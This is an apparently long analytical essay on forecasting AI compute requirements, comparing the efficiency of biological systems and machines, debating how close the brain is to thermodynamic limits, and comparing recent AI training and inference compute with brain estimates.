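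Another reader cited Srinivasa Ramanujan and John von Neumann, who did extraordinary mathematics with the same sort of brain as everyone else, as evidence that better algorithms can run on the same hardware. Their brains may have differed in ways nobody measured, and two examples can't show how much compute a machine would save. But they do suggest, in line with Erdil's point about variation, that an ordinary brain is far from the best possible at mathematics, whereas nobody is known to see a thousand times better than the average person.

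## What do nuclear power, aircraft and other machines show about biology's efficiency?

Living things and machines both do arithmetic, store energy, fly, pump blood and detect light, and people can often measure how they compare. Machines do millions of times better in some of these comparisons and thousands of times worse in others, so any guess about how a thinking machine would compare with a brain depends heavily on the choice of examples.

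### Uranium, fat and ATP

After arithmetic, nuclear power is the most lopsided example. A kilogram of uranium-235 contains 2.56 × 10²⁴ atoms, and each releases about 3.2 × 10⁻¹¹ joules when its nucleus splits:

2.56 × 10²⁴ atoms × 3.2 × 10⁻¹¹ joules = 8.2 × 10¹³ joules

Animals keep most of their energy reserves as fat, which holds about 9 kilocalories per gram, or 3.8 × 10⁷ joules per kilogram. Uranium-235 holds about two million times as much energy per kilogram.

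ATP, the molecule that carries energy within cells, is a poor comparison for uranium because it is a carrier and not a fuel. A cell charges ATP with energy from food, spends that energy almost at once and charges the same molecule again. An adult gets through tens of kilograms of ATP a day while never holding as much as one kilogram. Comparing uranium with ATP by weight makes the gap look far bigger, a factor of about 800 million, because the figure for ATP, only about 10⁵ joules per kilogram, counts a single use of each molecule.

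Even the factor of two million assumes pure uranium-235. Most nuclear power stations use fuel in which only 3 to 5% of the uranium is uranium-235, and this fuel releases roughly 100,000 times as much energy per kilogram as fat.

Nearly all of nuclear power's two-million-fold advantage over animals comes from the fuel. A nuclear power station turns about a third of its heat into electricity, and muscle turns perhaps a fifth to a quarter of the energy in food into movement, so they convert energy about equally well. But animals rely on chemical reactions, which rearrange electrons, and cannot use the much larger energies inside nuclei.

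### What evolution couldn't reach

Natural selection works through small changes and generally favours a change only if it helps the organism that carries it. An eye can evolve this way because a patch of light-sensitive cells is already useful, and each improvement makes it slightly more useful.

The early stages of a nuclear reactor would be useless to an evolving organism. A bare sphere of pure uranium-235 must weigh about 50 kilograms to sustain a chain reaction, and even a very favourable arrangement, with the uranium dissolved in water inside a reflector, needs most of a kilogram. Smaller amounts release energy only through slow radioactive decay, which produces about 60 millionths of a watt per kilogram, nearly 20,000 times less than a resting human body. A microbe that collected uranium would gain practically no energy and would damage its own DNA.

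Cells also have to build everything in water, at mild temperatures, from materials they can take in and handle. A typical power reactor keeps water at around 300 °C under high pressure in a thick steel vessel. Proteins fall apart well below that temperature.

About two billion years ago, groundwater seeped into uranium deposits in what is now Gabon and started fission chain reactions, which continued on and off for hundreds of thousands of years. As far as anyone knows, no organism ever made use of them. People built a working reactor in 1942, four years after they discovered fission. So if evolution never produced something, that is poor evidence that it is impossible, or even that it is hard for engineers to build.

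Nuclear power is a weaker guide to how much computation thinking needs. The transistor is the closest equivalent to fission in a computer, since cells couldn't build it either and it switches millions of times faster than a neuron fires. But faster parts alone don't reduce the number of operations a task takes. The minimum requirement could be far below the brain's level only if there were an algorithm that evolution didn't produce. The comparison with nuclear power makes such an algorithm easier to imagine, but it isn't evidence that one exists.

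Reactors outperform living things only in energy per kilogram of fuel. Nobody can build a reactor as small as a cell, and reactors can't repair or copy themselves, while a bacterium can do both and, in good conditions, copies itself in under an hour.

Where living things outperform machines, they are existence proofs of performance that engineers can aim for. 80,000 Hours notes in its introduction to the Shulman interview that some complex organisms copy themselves in days, and suggests that a few months could be a conservative estimate of how long a machine economy would take to copy all its parts.

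### Birds and aeroplanes

Some people argue that the brain is so intricate and efficient that a machine to match it must be a long way off. In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2021) thinks the brain's intricacy is almost no evidence for this.

Kokotajlo argues that evolution would have produced the brain we have even if a simple neural network ten times its size, trained for ten times as long, would be enough for transformative AI. A brain ten times larger would use ten times the energy and have trouble getting through the birth canal, and a childhood ten times longer would increase the risk of being eaten before adulthood. It was better to fit the same abilities into a smaller brain with instincts and specialised parts. Evolution was already testing millions of individuals over millions of generations, so it could find such refinements with little extra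 search. We should therefore expect an intricate brain whether or not a simple design would work. Someone who thought, before looking at the brain, that a simple design was as likely to work as not should still think so afterwards.

In the 1890s, a sceptic could have made similar objections to flying machines, since people didn't understand how birds kept their balance or soared for long distances without flapping. Kokotajlo thinks the key variable was engines' ratio of power to weight. He and a research assistant, Amogh Nanjajjar, collected figures for early engines and found that this ratio improved over time, and that powered flight arrived at about the time it matched that of bird muscle. He concludes that insight and experiment decided who invented the aeroplane, but not the decade in which it was invented.

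For AI, he proposes network size and training time as the key variables. Training a network as large as a human brain for a human lifetime would be the equivalent of matching bird muscle. He adds that more of the key variable can make up for missing knowledge. Leonardo da Vinci's flying machine wouldn't have worked even with an engine 100 times as powerful, but engines like that could have got people into the air with very crude designs.

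Kokotajlo himself calls the case weak evidence. He guessed the key variable before he had the data, which counts in his favour. But the muscle figure comes from one species of bird, and many of the steam engine figures include the weight of the whole locomotive.

Human-powered flight also gives a reason to doubt that bird muscle set the threshold. By Kokotajlo's estimate, human muscle at its peak produces about a tenth as much power per kilogram as bird muscle, yet in 1979 a cyclist pedalled an aircraft called the *Gossamer Albatross* across the English Channel. The minimum power per kilogram needed for flight must therefore always have been well below that of bird muscle. The requirement in 1903 happened to be close to bird muscle's level because of what people then knew about wings, propellers and light materials.

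A natural example can also lead forecasters to the wrong variable. Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022) imagines a Victorian scientist who notices that the Moon travels through space and infers that ships will do so once they are as big as the Moon. Ships were getting bigger, but this did not bring them closer to space travel. Engine power was a better variable for forecasting aircraft, because physics explains why an aircraft needs it. The size and training time of neural networks fall between these two cases, because networks do improve as they grow, but no theory predicts the size at which they should match a person.

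Kokotajlo accepts that a feature of the brain could be a real obstacle, but says a sceptic would have to show that AI needs the feature and that engineers won't work out how to provide it soon after they have large enough models and enough training time. He sketches such an argument about the brain's ability to learn from little data and calls it a good one, though he isn't yet convinced by it. He suspects that someone in 1895 could have made an equally plausible case that flying machines needed the energy efficiency of birds.

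AI Impacts' *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?* (2020) shows how wrong that would have been. It compares two animals and ten machines, including these:

| Flyer | Mass × distance per unit of energy (kg·m/J) | Distance per unit of energy (m/kJ) |
|---|---|---|
| Monarch butterfly | 0.21 | 350,000 |
| Wandering albatross | 2.2 | 240 |
| Wright Flyer | 0.042 | 0.13 |
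| *Gossamer Albatross* | 0.32 | 3.3 |
| Boeing 747-400 | 0.61 | 0.0021 |
| Airbus Zephyr S | 111.7 | 1,490 |

The Wright Flyer flew despite being about 50 times less efficient than an albatross at carrying weight. A 747 is within a factor of four of the albatross on that measure. But measured by distance per unit of energy, ignoring weight, a butterfly is more than 100 million times as efficient as a 747, mostly because the butterfly is so light.

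AI Impacts' figure for the Zephyr, a solar-powered drone it added in 2022, can't include all the energy the drone uses. The figure is 111.7 kg·m/J, which seems to make the Zephyr 50 times as efficient as the albatross. An aircraft in level flight through still air must spend at least enough energy to overcome its drag. If the figure covered all of that energy, the Zephyr's lift would have to be about 1,100 times its drag, while the best gliders reach about 70 times. AI Impacts did not count energy that an aircraft gains from sunlight in flight, which probably explains the result. Without the Zephyr, the albatross is between 1.7 and 7.7 times as efficient as the best machine.

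### Kidneys, cameras and solar panels

Cotra used a broader set of comparisons in her 2020 forecast. She told Daniel Filan in *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021) that human designs tend to be worse than nature's but are improving. Eyes, for example, have many more megapixels than cameras and take far less energy to make. When Filan asked how blind evolution could outdo clever engineers, Cotra answered that evolution has had billions of years, while a tiny fraction of humanity has worked on cameras for about a hundred years.

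The figures come from Paul Christiano's *How Much Worse are Human Engineered Artifacts than Evolution*, a rough document that dates from about 2018. It gives each factor as a power of ten:

| Machine and natural counterpart | Measure | Result for the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Dialysis machine and kidney | Energy used | 1,000 times worse |
| Artificial and natural heart | Energy used | 10–100 times worse |
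| Solar panel and plant | Efficiency | 10 times better |
| Solar panel and plant | Time to repay the cost of making it | 10,000 times worse |
| Fuel synthesis plant and liver | Time to repay the cost of making it | 100 times worse |
| V100 chip and brain | FLOP/s per watt | 10–100 times worse |
| V100 chip and brain | Energy to manufacture | 10,000 times worse |
| Camera sensor and eye | Overall performance for a given power | 1,000–10,000 times worse |
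| Machine and animal locomotion | Energy used | 100 times worse |

Christiano concludes that human devices typically need 100 to 1,000 times as much energy or mass as their natural counterparts for the same performance, and cost a further 100 to 10,000 times as much to make.

How far solar panels outperform plants depends on what is measured. A commercial panel turns about 20% of the sunlight that hits it into electricity, while most crops store around 1% over a growing season. Plants produce storable fuel, which is harder to make than electricity, but Christiano estimates that people can turn electricity into chemical fuel at about 40% efficiency. The panel would then convert about 8% of the sunlight into fuel, which is still more than most crops store.

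Plants recover the energy used to build them much faster than solar installations do. The fastest-growing water plants double in about half a day, so they recover that energy in about the same time. Christiano estimates that a solar installation takes 4,000 days. He converts its entire price into electricity at five cents per kilowatt-hour, which treats wages and profits as if they were energy. He thinks this method may overstate evolution's advantage by up to a factor of ten.

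Many of the other figures are about as rough. The document's calculation for fuel storage gives 20,000 hours for the machines and 12 hours for the liver, a ratio of about 1,700, but its table says 100. It also estimates that solar panels are 50 times heavier than leaves of the same area, assuming that a standard panel covers 10 square metres. The true figure is about 1.5, so the ratio should be about 350.

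The dialysis figure overstates biology's advantage. Christiano compares the machine's average of 170 watts with a guess of 0.5 watts for the kidneys, based on their share of the body's weight. But kidneys use a lot of energy for their weight, something like 7% of a resting body's total, or 5 to 6 watts. Using that figure makes the machine about 30 times worse than the kidneys, instead of 1,000 times.

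### Is the list a fair sample?

Five of the seven pairs compare a machine with an organ, which may favour biology because the organ defines the task. On the other hand, the pairs leave out some of the worst machines. Christiano notes that for many organs, nobody tries to build an artificial version, because a device 100 times less efficient than the original would be useless to a patient.

Christiano's document also omits most of the things machines do best. AI Impacts' *Comparison of naturally evolved and engineered solutions* proposes 32 problems on which to compare engineers with evolution, including travelling quickly, building high, lifting heavy things and recording sound. No animal comes close to a rocket's speed or a crane's strength. Christiano's document covers only about half a dozen of the 32, not including arithmetic or nuclear power.

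Even a fair sample of machines would help with computation only if the gap between biology and machines were similar across fields. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, a discussion that Yudkowsky started, a commenter who defends Cotra's forecast says this is the part that worries him. He thinks the evidence for a constant gap is small and fragile, but suggests why one might exist. If evolution and engineers have both explored only a small part of the possible designs, how much each has explored might matter more than the field. He proposes checking whether the gap was equally constant across fields in 1950 or 2000.

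Christiano's own figures suggest that if computing, solar panels and camera sensors were all about equally far behind nature in 2018, they can't have been in 2000, because they improved at different rates. He estimates that computing per watt improved about a thousandfold after 2000, while solar panels have become only 100 times cheaper since the 1960s. In the camera sensor study he used, which ran to 2008, no sensor clearly beat one from 2003.

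The commenter's explanation also fails where evolution couldn't search, as with fission, or where there was little selection pressure, as with long multiplication. In those cases, machines outperform biology by enormous factors. Early machines have usually been worse than animals at seeing, moving and flying, which evolution had long refined. It isn't obvious which group thinking belongs to, and different parts of it may belong to different groups.

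### From devices to FLOP/s

Cotra derived the 10¹⁶ FLOP/s in her training formula from her figure for the brain. She divided that figure by ten because a transformative system wouldn't need to be quite as capable as a person, and multiplied by 100 to allow for worse design.

The factor of 100 is at the favourable end of Christiano's typical range. If we use all his comparisons except those about the cost of making things, machines range from ten times better than biology to 10,000 times worse, and the requirement would be between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. Including fission would lower the bottom of the range to 5 × 10⁸ FLOP/s, slower than an old laptop, but this mostly shows that choosing a particular example can produce a very low estimate.

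A more basic problem is that Christiano's comparisons measure energy, mass and cost, while Cotra needed to estimate a number of operations. A chip that uses 100 times as much energy per FLOP as the brain doesn't need more FLOP to do the same job. None of Christiano's comparisons is between an evolved algorithm and a human-designed one.

Cotra did look for more direct evidence by comparing AI systems with animals. According to *Biological Anchors*, she judged that AlphaStar used about as much running compute as a honeybee's brain and seemed about as impressive. Alexander fairly asks what a bee and a StarCraft player are both supposed to be impressive at, but this comparison is at least about computation.

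The size of the adjustment strongly affects a forecast. By Cotra's formula, a network ten times larger also needs about six times as many training examples, so its training takes about 60 times as much compute. The five orders of magnitude between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁹ FLOP/s therefore become nine in training compute. Covering those nine orders takes about 16 years at the growth in effective compute that Cotra assumed, and almost nine years at the growth that actually occurred.

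## Is the brain already near a physical limit?

Christiano found that a chip performs 10 to 100 times fewer FLOP/s per watt than a brain. We can also compare the brain's energy use with the physical minimum for any computer. If the brain were already close to that minimum, no machine could perform the same operations on much less power, though one might still do the same thinking with fewer operations.

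### The least heat from erasing a bit

A box that holds a single gas molecule and has a removable wall across the middle can store one bit. The bit is 0 if the molecule is in the left half and 1 if it is in the right. Erasing the bit means resetting it to 0 whatever it was before, so the box keeps no trace of the old value. One way to do this is to remove the wall and slowly push in a piston from the right until the molecule is confined to the left half.

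The molecule keeps hitting the piston, so pushing the piston in takes work. The molecule's average pressure is kT/V, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin), T is the temperature in kelvins and V is the volume. Adding up the work as the volume halves gives kT ln 2, where ln 2 is about 0.693. The molecule ends at the same temperature, so all of this energy has left the box as heat.

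A cleverer mechanism can't avoid releasing this heat. Erasing a bit turns two possible states into one, which lowers the box's entropy by k ln 2. By the second law of thermodynamics, total entropy can't fall, so the surroundings must take in at least kT ln 2 of heat. The physicist Rolf Landauer connected erasure with heat in 1961, and this minimum is now called the *Landauer limit*. Physicists first measured the heat from erasing a single bit about fifty years later. They trapped a tiny bead in a pair of wells made with a laser and tracked it as it flipped between them (Johnston 2012, *Wiping data will cost you energy*).

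Body temperature is about 310 kelvins, so the limit for a brain is:

1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit

20 watts ÷ 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules ≈ 6.7 × 10²¹ erasures per second

*Necessary conditions for a self-reading loop* (2026) calculates this as 78 billion erasures per second for each neuron. Carlsmith estimates that the average neuron fires at most about once a second.

### Half a million times the minimum

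In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky says the brain computes about half a million times less efficiently than the thermodynamic limit allows. He attributes this to neurons having to pump thousands of ions back across each stretch of membrane after a signal.

He contrasts this with ATP synthase, the enzyme that makes ATP, which may be close to 100% efficient. ATP synthase is more than 1.5 billion years old and nearly everything a cell does depends on it, so it has been under strong selection for a very long time. Neurons are younger, and general intelligence is younger still. The example shows that evolution can come very close to a physical limit. But ATP synthase converts energy rather than computing, so its efficiency isn't directly comparable with a brain's.

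Yudkowsky doesn't show how he got half a million. Dividing 6.7 × 10²¹ by 500,000 gives about 10¹⁶, so his figure would be right if the brain did 10¹⁶ one-bit operations per second. If we count only the signals that arrive at synapses, perhaps 10¹⁴ per second, the brain uses nearly 70 million times the minimum energy. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) warns that efficiency comparisons are meaningful only if people state what they are counting.

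### Cannell's defence of the brain

Cannell replied in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* that Yudkowsky didn't understand how the Landauer limit works. He relied on his earlier calculations in *Brain Efficiency*, which concludes that the brain is probably within about a factor of ten of the energy limit for a computer of its size. He cares about this partly because he thinks an efficient brain would leave AI less room for sudden improvement.

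His calculations start with how reliably a computer can hold a bit. Heat can flip a bit by accident, with a probability of roughly e^(−E/kT) if an energy E holds the bit in place. If E is only kT ln 2, that probability is one half and the bit is useless. At 0.1 electronvolts (an electronvolt, or eV, is 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules) the error rate is a percent or two, and at 1 eV it is less than one in 10¹⁶. A computer that needs reliable bits and throws away the energy of each one it erases will therefore use about 50 times the Landauer limit.

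Cannell thinks that when a spike arrives, a synapse multiplies the incoming signal by the strength of the connection, representing the numbers with groups of charged particles. The size of such a group varies randomly by about its square root. To tell 256 levels apart, the precision of an 8-bit number, a synapse therefore needs about 256², or 65,536, particles, which Cannell rounds up to 100,000. Assuming roughly 0.1 eV per particle and 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ operations per second, he gets 0.1 to 1 watt for all the brain's synapses. He adds that about 100,000 ions do cross the membrane when a typical synapse responds.

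The last large cost is moving signals. Cannell treats a wire as a row of tiny tiles, each about a nanometre long, and assumes that passing a bit from one tile to the next uses up to 1 eV. For the brain's wiring, about a million kilometres of it, this gives:

10 bits per second × 10¹⁸ nanometres × 10⁻¹⁹ joules = 1 watt

Synapses and wiring together then need up to about 2 watts, and Cannell puts the brain's actual consumption at about 10.

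Cannell also infers from the efficiency of DNA copying that neurons are probably efficient. By his count, a cell uses one ATP molecule for each bit of DNA it copies, which he puts within a factor of ten of the limit. One ATP molecule releases about 8 × 10⁻²⁰ joules, nearly 30 times kT ln 2, so this is true only if the limit includes extra energy for reliability. His inference is a reasonable starting guess, but evolution has had far more opportunity to refine DNA copying than neurons, because every organism copies DNA and life has done so for billions of years.

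The result for synapses depends heavily on 8-bit precision. A synapse with 5-bit precision needs only about 1,000 particles, 64 times fewer than one with 8-bit precision, and Cannell cites measurements that average around 5 bits. He answers that the most precise synapses account for most of the energy, and that artificial networks need 5 to 8 bits for each connection to learn well.

### What physics requires and what engineers can build

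The pseudonymous writer DaemonicSigil objected in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* that the laws of physics don't require any of the extra energy that Cannell says computation needs.

A reliable bit needs a high energy barrier, but a computer can recover most of the energy it uses by lowering the barrier, moving the bit slowly to its new state and raising the barrier again. The minimum that has to end up as heat is kT ln 2.

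DaemonicSigil also thinks that a machine need not use large numbers of particles to multiply. Cannell's method takes about 6,000 eV for an 8-bit multiplication, while a digital circuit that erases the sixteen bits of input could in principle use less than 0.32 eV. That figure is very optimistic because it assumes the circuit erases nothing at intermediate steps, and Cannell objected that it ignored what practical multipliers and their wiring need.

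As for wires, moving a bit has no minimum cost. A hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance for free.

Both of them cited Michael Frank, a researcher in low-energy computing. Cannell quoted him as saying that any reliable, irreversible device must use about 1 eV per operation at room temperature, "full stop, end of story". Frank later commented on DaemonicSigil's follow-up, *time and energy costs to erase a bit*, and explained that he had meant conventional machines, which discard the energy of their signals. He wrote that more complicated ways of erasing a bit can in theory use somewhat less energy, but they generally take longer, and the equipment that controls them may itself use substantial energy.

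DaemonicSigil was right about what physics requires, while Frank's warnings are about what would work in practice. Cannell replied that he had always meant ordinary irreversible computers, and agreed that he should say "limits for conventional computation". That claim is much weaker, because a new invention can lower a limit on the devices people know how to build, just as it can lower a present requirement.

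### Wires and a prize

Both chips and brains spend a lot of energy on communication. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* reports that a chip may use 64,000 times as much energy to fetch two numbers from memory as to add them. *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use* estimates that the human cortex uses 0.1 watts for computation and 3.5 watts for long-distance communication.

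In *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses*, Byrnes disputed Cannell's figure for wires. The energy to send a bit down a wire rises with the square of the voltage. Ordinary transistors need about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, but a wire could carry a readable signal at about 0.7 millivolts. Chip designers use the higher voltage for both transistors and wires, so the wires use roughly 500,000 times as much energy as they need.

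A chip could avoid this waste if it had a microscopic voltage converter at every transistor or a new kind of low-voltage switch. Byrnes thinks several such devices are physically sound, and researchers have demonstrated some in the laboratory, but he doesn't expect anyone to mass-produce them soon.

An ordinary coaxial cable loses less energy than Cannell's bound allows. A commenter called spxtr considered 100 metres of cable with 1 watt of signal going in, of which 0.906 watts turns into heat. In theory, the signal that reaches the far end can carry 160 billion bits per second. The loss is therefore about 6 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per bit per millimetre, nearly 200 times less than the 10⁻¹⁴ that Cannell had presented as a minimum.

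Cannell answered that such cables are enormous compared with wires on a chip. He regretted the word "fundamental" and said he had meant that thinner wires use more energy. He still saw a real barrier, because axons and copper wires on chips use similar amounts of energy per bit even though evolution and engineers arrived at them separately. Byrnes called the match a coincidence. The standard formula for a wire at 500 millivolts also gives a number close to Cannell's, so the match isn't evidence that Cannell's tiles describe anything real.

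Much of this argument came from a contest that Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel announced in April 2023 in *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*. He had been impressed by Cannell's essay but felt unable to assess it. Yudkowsky commented that about 10,000 neurotransmitter molecules carry each signal across a synapse and that the cell then has to take them back up. He couldn't see how such a system could be within even a factor of 1,000 of the physical limit. Cannell replied that a synapse has to do work to store a connection strength, multiply by it and adjust it. Yudkowsky answered that this didn't explain why the work should need so many molecules.

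The contest drew more than a hundred detailed comments. According to *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*, Byrnes, DaemonicSigil, spxtr and Ege Erdil won $150 each in July, and Cannell supplied part of the money himself. Gietelink Oldenziel, who judged the entries as a layman, rewarded new technical arguments and didn't rule on who was right. He had once given a talk on Cannell's views but now described himself as much more sceptical. He thought the model of wires as tiles was probably invalid, though he found many of Cannell's points about design trade-offs sensible.

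### Reversible, optical and superconducting machines

An ordinary AND gate outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. An output of 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs, so the gate has lost information and must give off heat. *Reversible computing* uses gates that keep enough information to reconstruct their inputs. These gates erase nothing, so the Landauer limit sets no minimum on the energy they use.

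A reversible machine must also store its intermediate results or run backwards to clear them, which takes extra steps. Errors build up, and correcting them requires erasing bits, which reversible computing is meant to avoid. *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* expresses doubt that reversible machines could ever work at the speeds processors need. Cannell said the whole field was roughly Frank and some graduate students. Frank himself says a lot of work remains before anyone can prove the idea practical.

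Light can carry signals a long way with little loss, but Byrnes and Cannell agree that its wavelength is about a thousand times too large for the short, dense connections inside a chip. Byrnes knows of no plan for optical links efficient enough to replace most of a chip's wiring.

Superconducting wires have no electrical resistance, and some materials superconduct at the temperature of liquid nitrogen, 77 kelvins. DaemonicSigil thinks Cannell dismissed them too quickly. The benefit would come from the wires' lack of resistance, because cooling doesn't reduce the total energy needed to erase bits. Erasing a bit at 77 kelvins gives off only a quarter as much heat as at body temperature, but a refrigerator has to pump that heat into the warmer surroundings, and even a perfect refrigerator would use enough energy to cancel the saving.

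### What measurements show

Since the contest, neuroscientists have published new figures for the energy neurons use. *Shared input and recurrency in neural networks for metabolically efficient information transmission* (2024) estimates that one spike in a large neuron uses 500 million ATP molecules. Changing the neuron's voltage by 100 millivolts takes at least 94 million sodium ions. The paper multiplies this by four because potassium leaks out while sodium flows in, divides by three because one ATP molecule pumps out three sodium ions, and multiplies by four again to include the axon.

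The first factor of four may be too high. *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand*, a 2025 review, reports that sodium entry during a spike is only 25% above the theoretical minimum. With that correction, the spike would need about 160 million ATP molecules.

Synapses also appear to be tuned to save energy. *Efficient coding predicts synaptic conductance* describes experiments in which researchers made synapses in the visual system stronger or weaker than normal. Stronger synapses transmitted more bits per second, but synapses of normal strength transmitted the most bits per joule.

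These results support Cannell's view that evolution made neurons energy-efficient, but only as devices that work by moving ions. Even the minimum energy for charging a membrane with ions is billions of times the Landauer limit of kT ln 2. *Information thermodynamics* (2024), a review, estimates that sending one bit through a chemical synapse takes about 10⁵ kT. That is 140,000 times the Landauer limit and within a factor of four of Yudkowsky's figure of half a million.

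The gap is larger when measured by energy per synaptic operation. *More than MACs* (2025) estimates that the brain performs 3.5 to 35 trillion synaptic operations per joule, so each one uses 10 million to 100 million times the limit.

Ma and Guo (2026) reach the opposite conclusion in a peer-reviewed paper, *Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain*. They say the brain's computing and communication use about 3 watts when the Landauer limit is 2.37 watts, which makes the brain 79% efficient. The 2.37 watts comes from a model in which groups of neurons store information in long repeating patterns of activity. Ma and Guo use this model to estimate that a brain can perform at most 6.24 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. A related preprint, *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025), shows that the calculation then counts the energy of erasing 128 bits for each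 FLOP.

Nobody has observed a brain doing close to that much arithmetic. The same formula gives a minimum of 0.0004 watts and an efficiency of about 0.01% if Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s replaces the modelled figure. Ma and Guo cite the 79% as support for their model, but the higher a model's estimate of the brain's computation, the more efficient the brain will look.

| What counts as one operation | Joules | Multiple of the Landauer limit | Source |
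|---|---|---|---|
| Copying one bit of DNA | 8 × 10⁻²⁰ | 30 | Cannell's count |
| One FLOP | 5 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 160 | Ma and Guo |
| Sending one bit through a synapse | 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 140,000 | *Information thermodynamics* |
| One synaptic operation, with a share of all the brain's energy | 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ to 3 × 10⁻¹³ | 10 million to 100 million | *More than MACs* |
| One spike in a large neuron | 4 × 10⁻¹¹ | 13 billion | *Shared input and recurrency in neural networks for metabolically efficient information transmission* |

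A spike reaches thousands of synapses, and a FLOP involves many bits, so using many times the limit doesn't by itself mean that energy is wasted. But all the figures for brains except Ma and Guo's are far above the limit, and Yudkowsky's figure of half a million times the limit is well within their range.

### Efficient parts can run wasteful methods

The energy a task takes is the number of operations multiplied by the energy per operation. The Landauer limit applies only to the energy per operation.

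For example, multiplying two 1,024 × 1,024 matrices with the schoolbook method takes nearly four times as many multiplications as with Strassen's. On the same chip, the schoolbook method therefore uses nearly four times as much energy for multiplying, and the ratio would be the same even if every multiplication took the least energy physically possible.

The gap is much wider for five-digit multiplication, where a brain that runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s does 8 × 10¹⁶ FLOP while a chip does one. Even if each of the brain's FLOP used only the energy needed to erase a single bit at the Landauer limit, the total would be 0.00024 joules, about 24 million times the 10 picojoules that an existing chip uses for the multiplication itself.

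Yudkowsky and Cannell both draw conclusions about the brain's software too readily from arguments about its hardware. Yudkowsky argues that neurons waste energy, then immediately says that the brain's software is less than 1% as efficient as the theoretical maximum. Cannell argues in the other direction that evolution optimised the brain's wiring and learning methods at the same time as its hardware. His argument has some merit, because spikes use a lot of energy and evolution therefore had a reason to favour methods that use few of them. But that pressure applied only to tasks that mattered for survival, and it could refine only methods that evolution had already found. Cannell himself calls his argument about software "softer and less quantitative" than the one about hardware.

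The minimum requirement is an amount of computation, so settling the argument about energy wouldn't change it. Even if Cannell were right about the energy efficiency of every wire and synapse, a better algorithm might do the brain's work with a thousandth of the operations. If Yudkowsky's factor of half a million is right, engineers could in principle build hardware that does the same operations on far less power, but it might still have to do as many of them.

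### Would the electricity bill matter?

Byrnes thought some of Cannell's physics was wrong but at first didn't want to spend time on it because he didn't think it mattered. Suppose a machine on silicon chips performed about as well as a person but used 1,000 times as much power as a brain. It would draw 20 kilowatts, which at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour costs $3 an hour, less than half the US federal minimum wage of $7.25. Byrnes said the electricity would cost well below the minimum wage where he lived. This leaves out the price of the chips, which he expected the world to run out of long before it ran out of electricity to power them.

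Cannell largely agreed, and said that the supply of chips was by far the tightest constraint at the time. He made an exception for robots, where energy efficiency is extremely important. He also pointed out that the world produces less than 5 terawatts, by which he must have meant electricity. At 20 kilowatts each, that could run at most 250 million such machines. This is still a high limit, because 250 million machines running 168 hours a week would work as many hours as about a billion people with full-time jobs.

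*The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* is more pessimistic, arguing that a superintelligence built with present-day semiconductors would need far more energy than civilisation can supply. Byrnes was considering a machine at about the human level, so the two claims don't directly conflict. But the pessimistic claim depends on how many operations a superintelligence would need, and that number can't be derived from either the Landauer limit or the brain's 20 watts.

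## How do current AI systems compare with the brain?

Training the largest AI models of 2026 took hundreds of times more computation than a person's brain performs while growing up, and perhaps a million times more words than a child hears. Yet such a model can write a page with a small fraction of the computation a person's brain performs while writing one. Whether the model or the brain uses less energy depends on what we count.

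An AI model that matches people at a task is also an existence proof. Because people already know how to build it, the compute it uses is an upper bound on what the task requires with current methods, whereas the brain's compute is an upper bound only on what the task would require with the best possible method.

AI's success at one task doesn't prove that it can match people at others. OpenAI's AI settled the exponent of matrix multiplication, which no person had managed. But in a report of 17 November 2026, listed in Epoch AI's *Publications*, six models attempted tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee. The models included Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

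### Training compute

Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, had the largest training run for which Epoch AI has an estimate. It took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 500 times the 10²⁴ FLOP that a brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would perform in 32 years. If the brain runs at 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the top of Carlsmith's range for the mechanistic method, training Grok 4 took five times as much computation as the brain performs in that time. At the bottom of the range, it took 50,000 times as much.

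Some newer models are probably larger. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a forum analysis, puts the largest of 2026 at about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Developers often don't publish enough to check such figures. In those cases, Epoch AI sometimes estimates a model's training compute from its benchmark scores, according to its *Models over 1e25 FLOP*. Those estimates can't be used to work out how much compute a given ability needs, because they already assume a relationship between compute and ability.

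Engineers have used hundreds of times as much computation as the lifetime figure, and their systems still can't replace an Epoch employee, so the figure was far too low as an estimate of what their methods would need. Cotra's adjusted median of 10²⁸ FLOP allowed for methods that need more computation than the lifetime figure, and no known training run has reached that median.

### The computation in a page of writing

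A language model produces text one token at a time. For each token it does roughly one multiplication and one addition with every *active parameter*, meaning every parameter it uses for that token. *My picture of the present in AI*, another forum estimate, suggests that a model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP would have about 1.2 trillion active parameters. A page of 500 words is about 650 tokens, so writing it takes:

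2 FLOP × (1.2 × 10¹²) parameters × 650 tokens ≈ 1.6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP

A brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s performs as many FLOP as the model in under two seconds. If a person takes an hour to write the page, the brain performs 3.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, about 2,300 times as many as the model. The hour is a guess, but just typing 500 words at 40 words a minute takes more than twelve minutes, during which the brain performs nearly 500 times as many FLOP as the model.

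The uncertainty about the brain matters more. If the brain performs 10¹³ FLOP/s, an hour of writing takes only 23 times as much computation as the model uses to write its page. If the model first wrote 10,000 tokens of reasoning, the two amounts would be nearly equal. As with long multiplication, the comparison also counts all of the brain's computation as part of the task.

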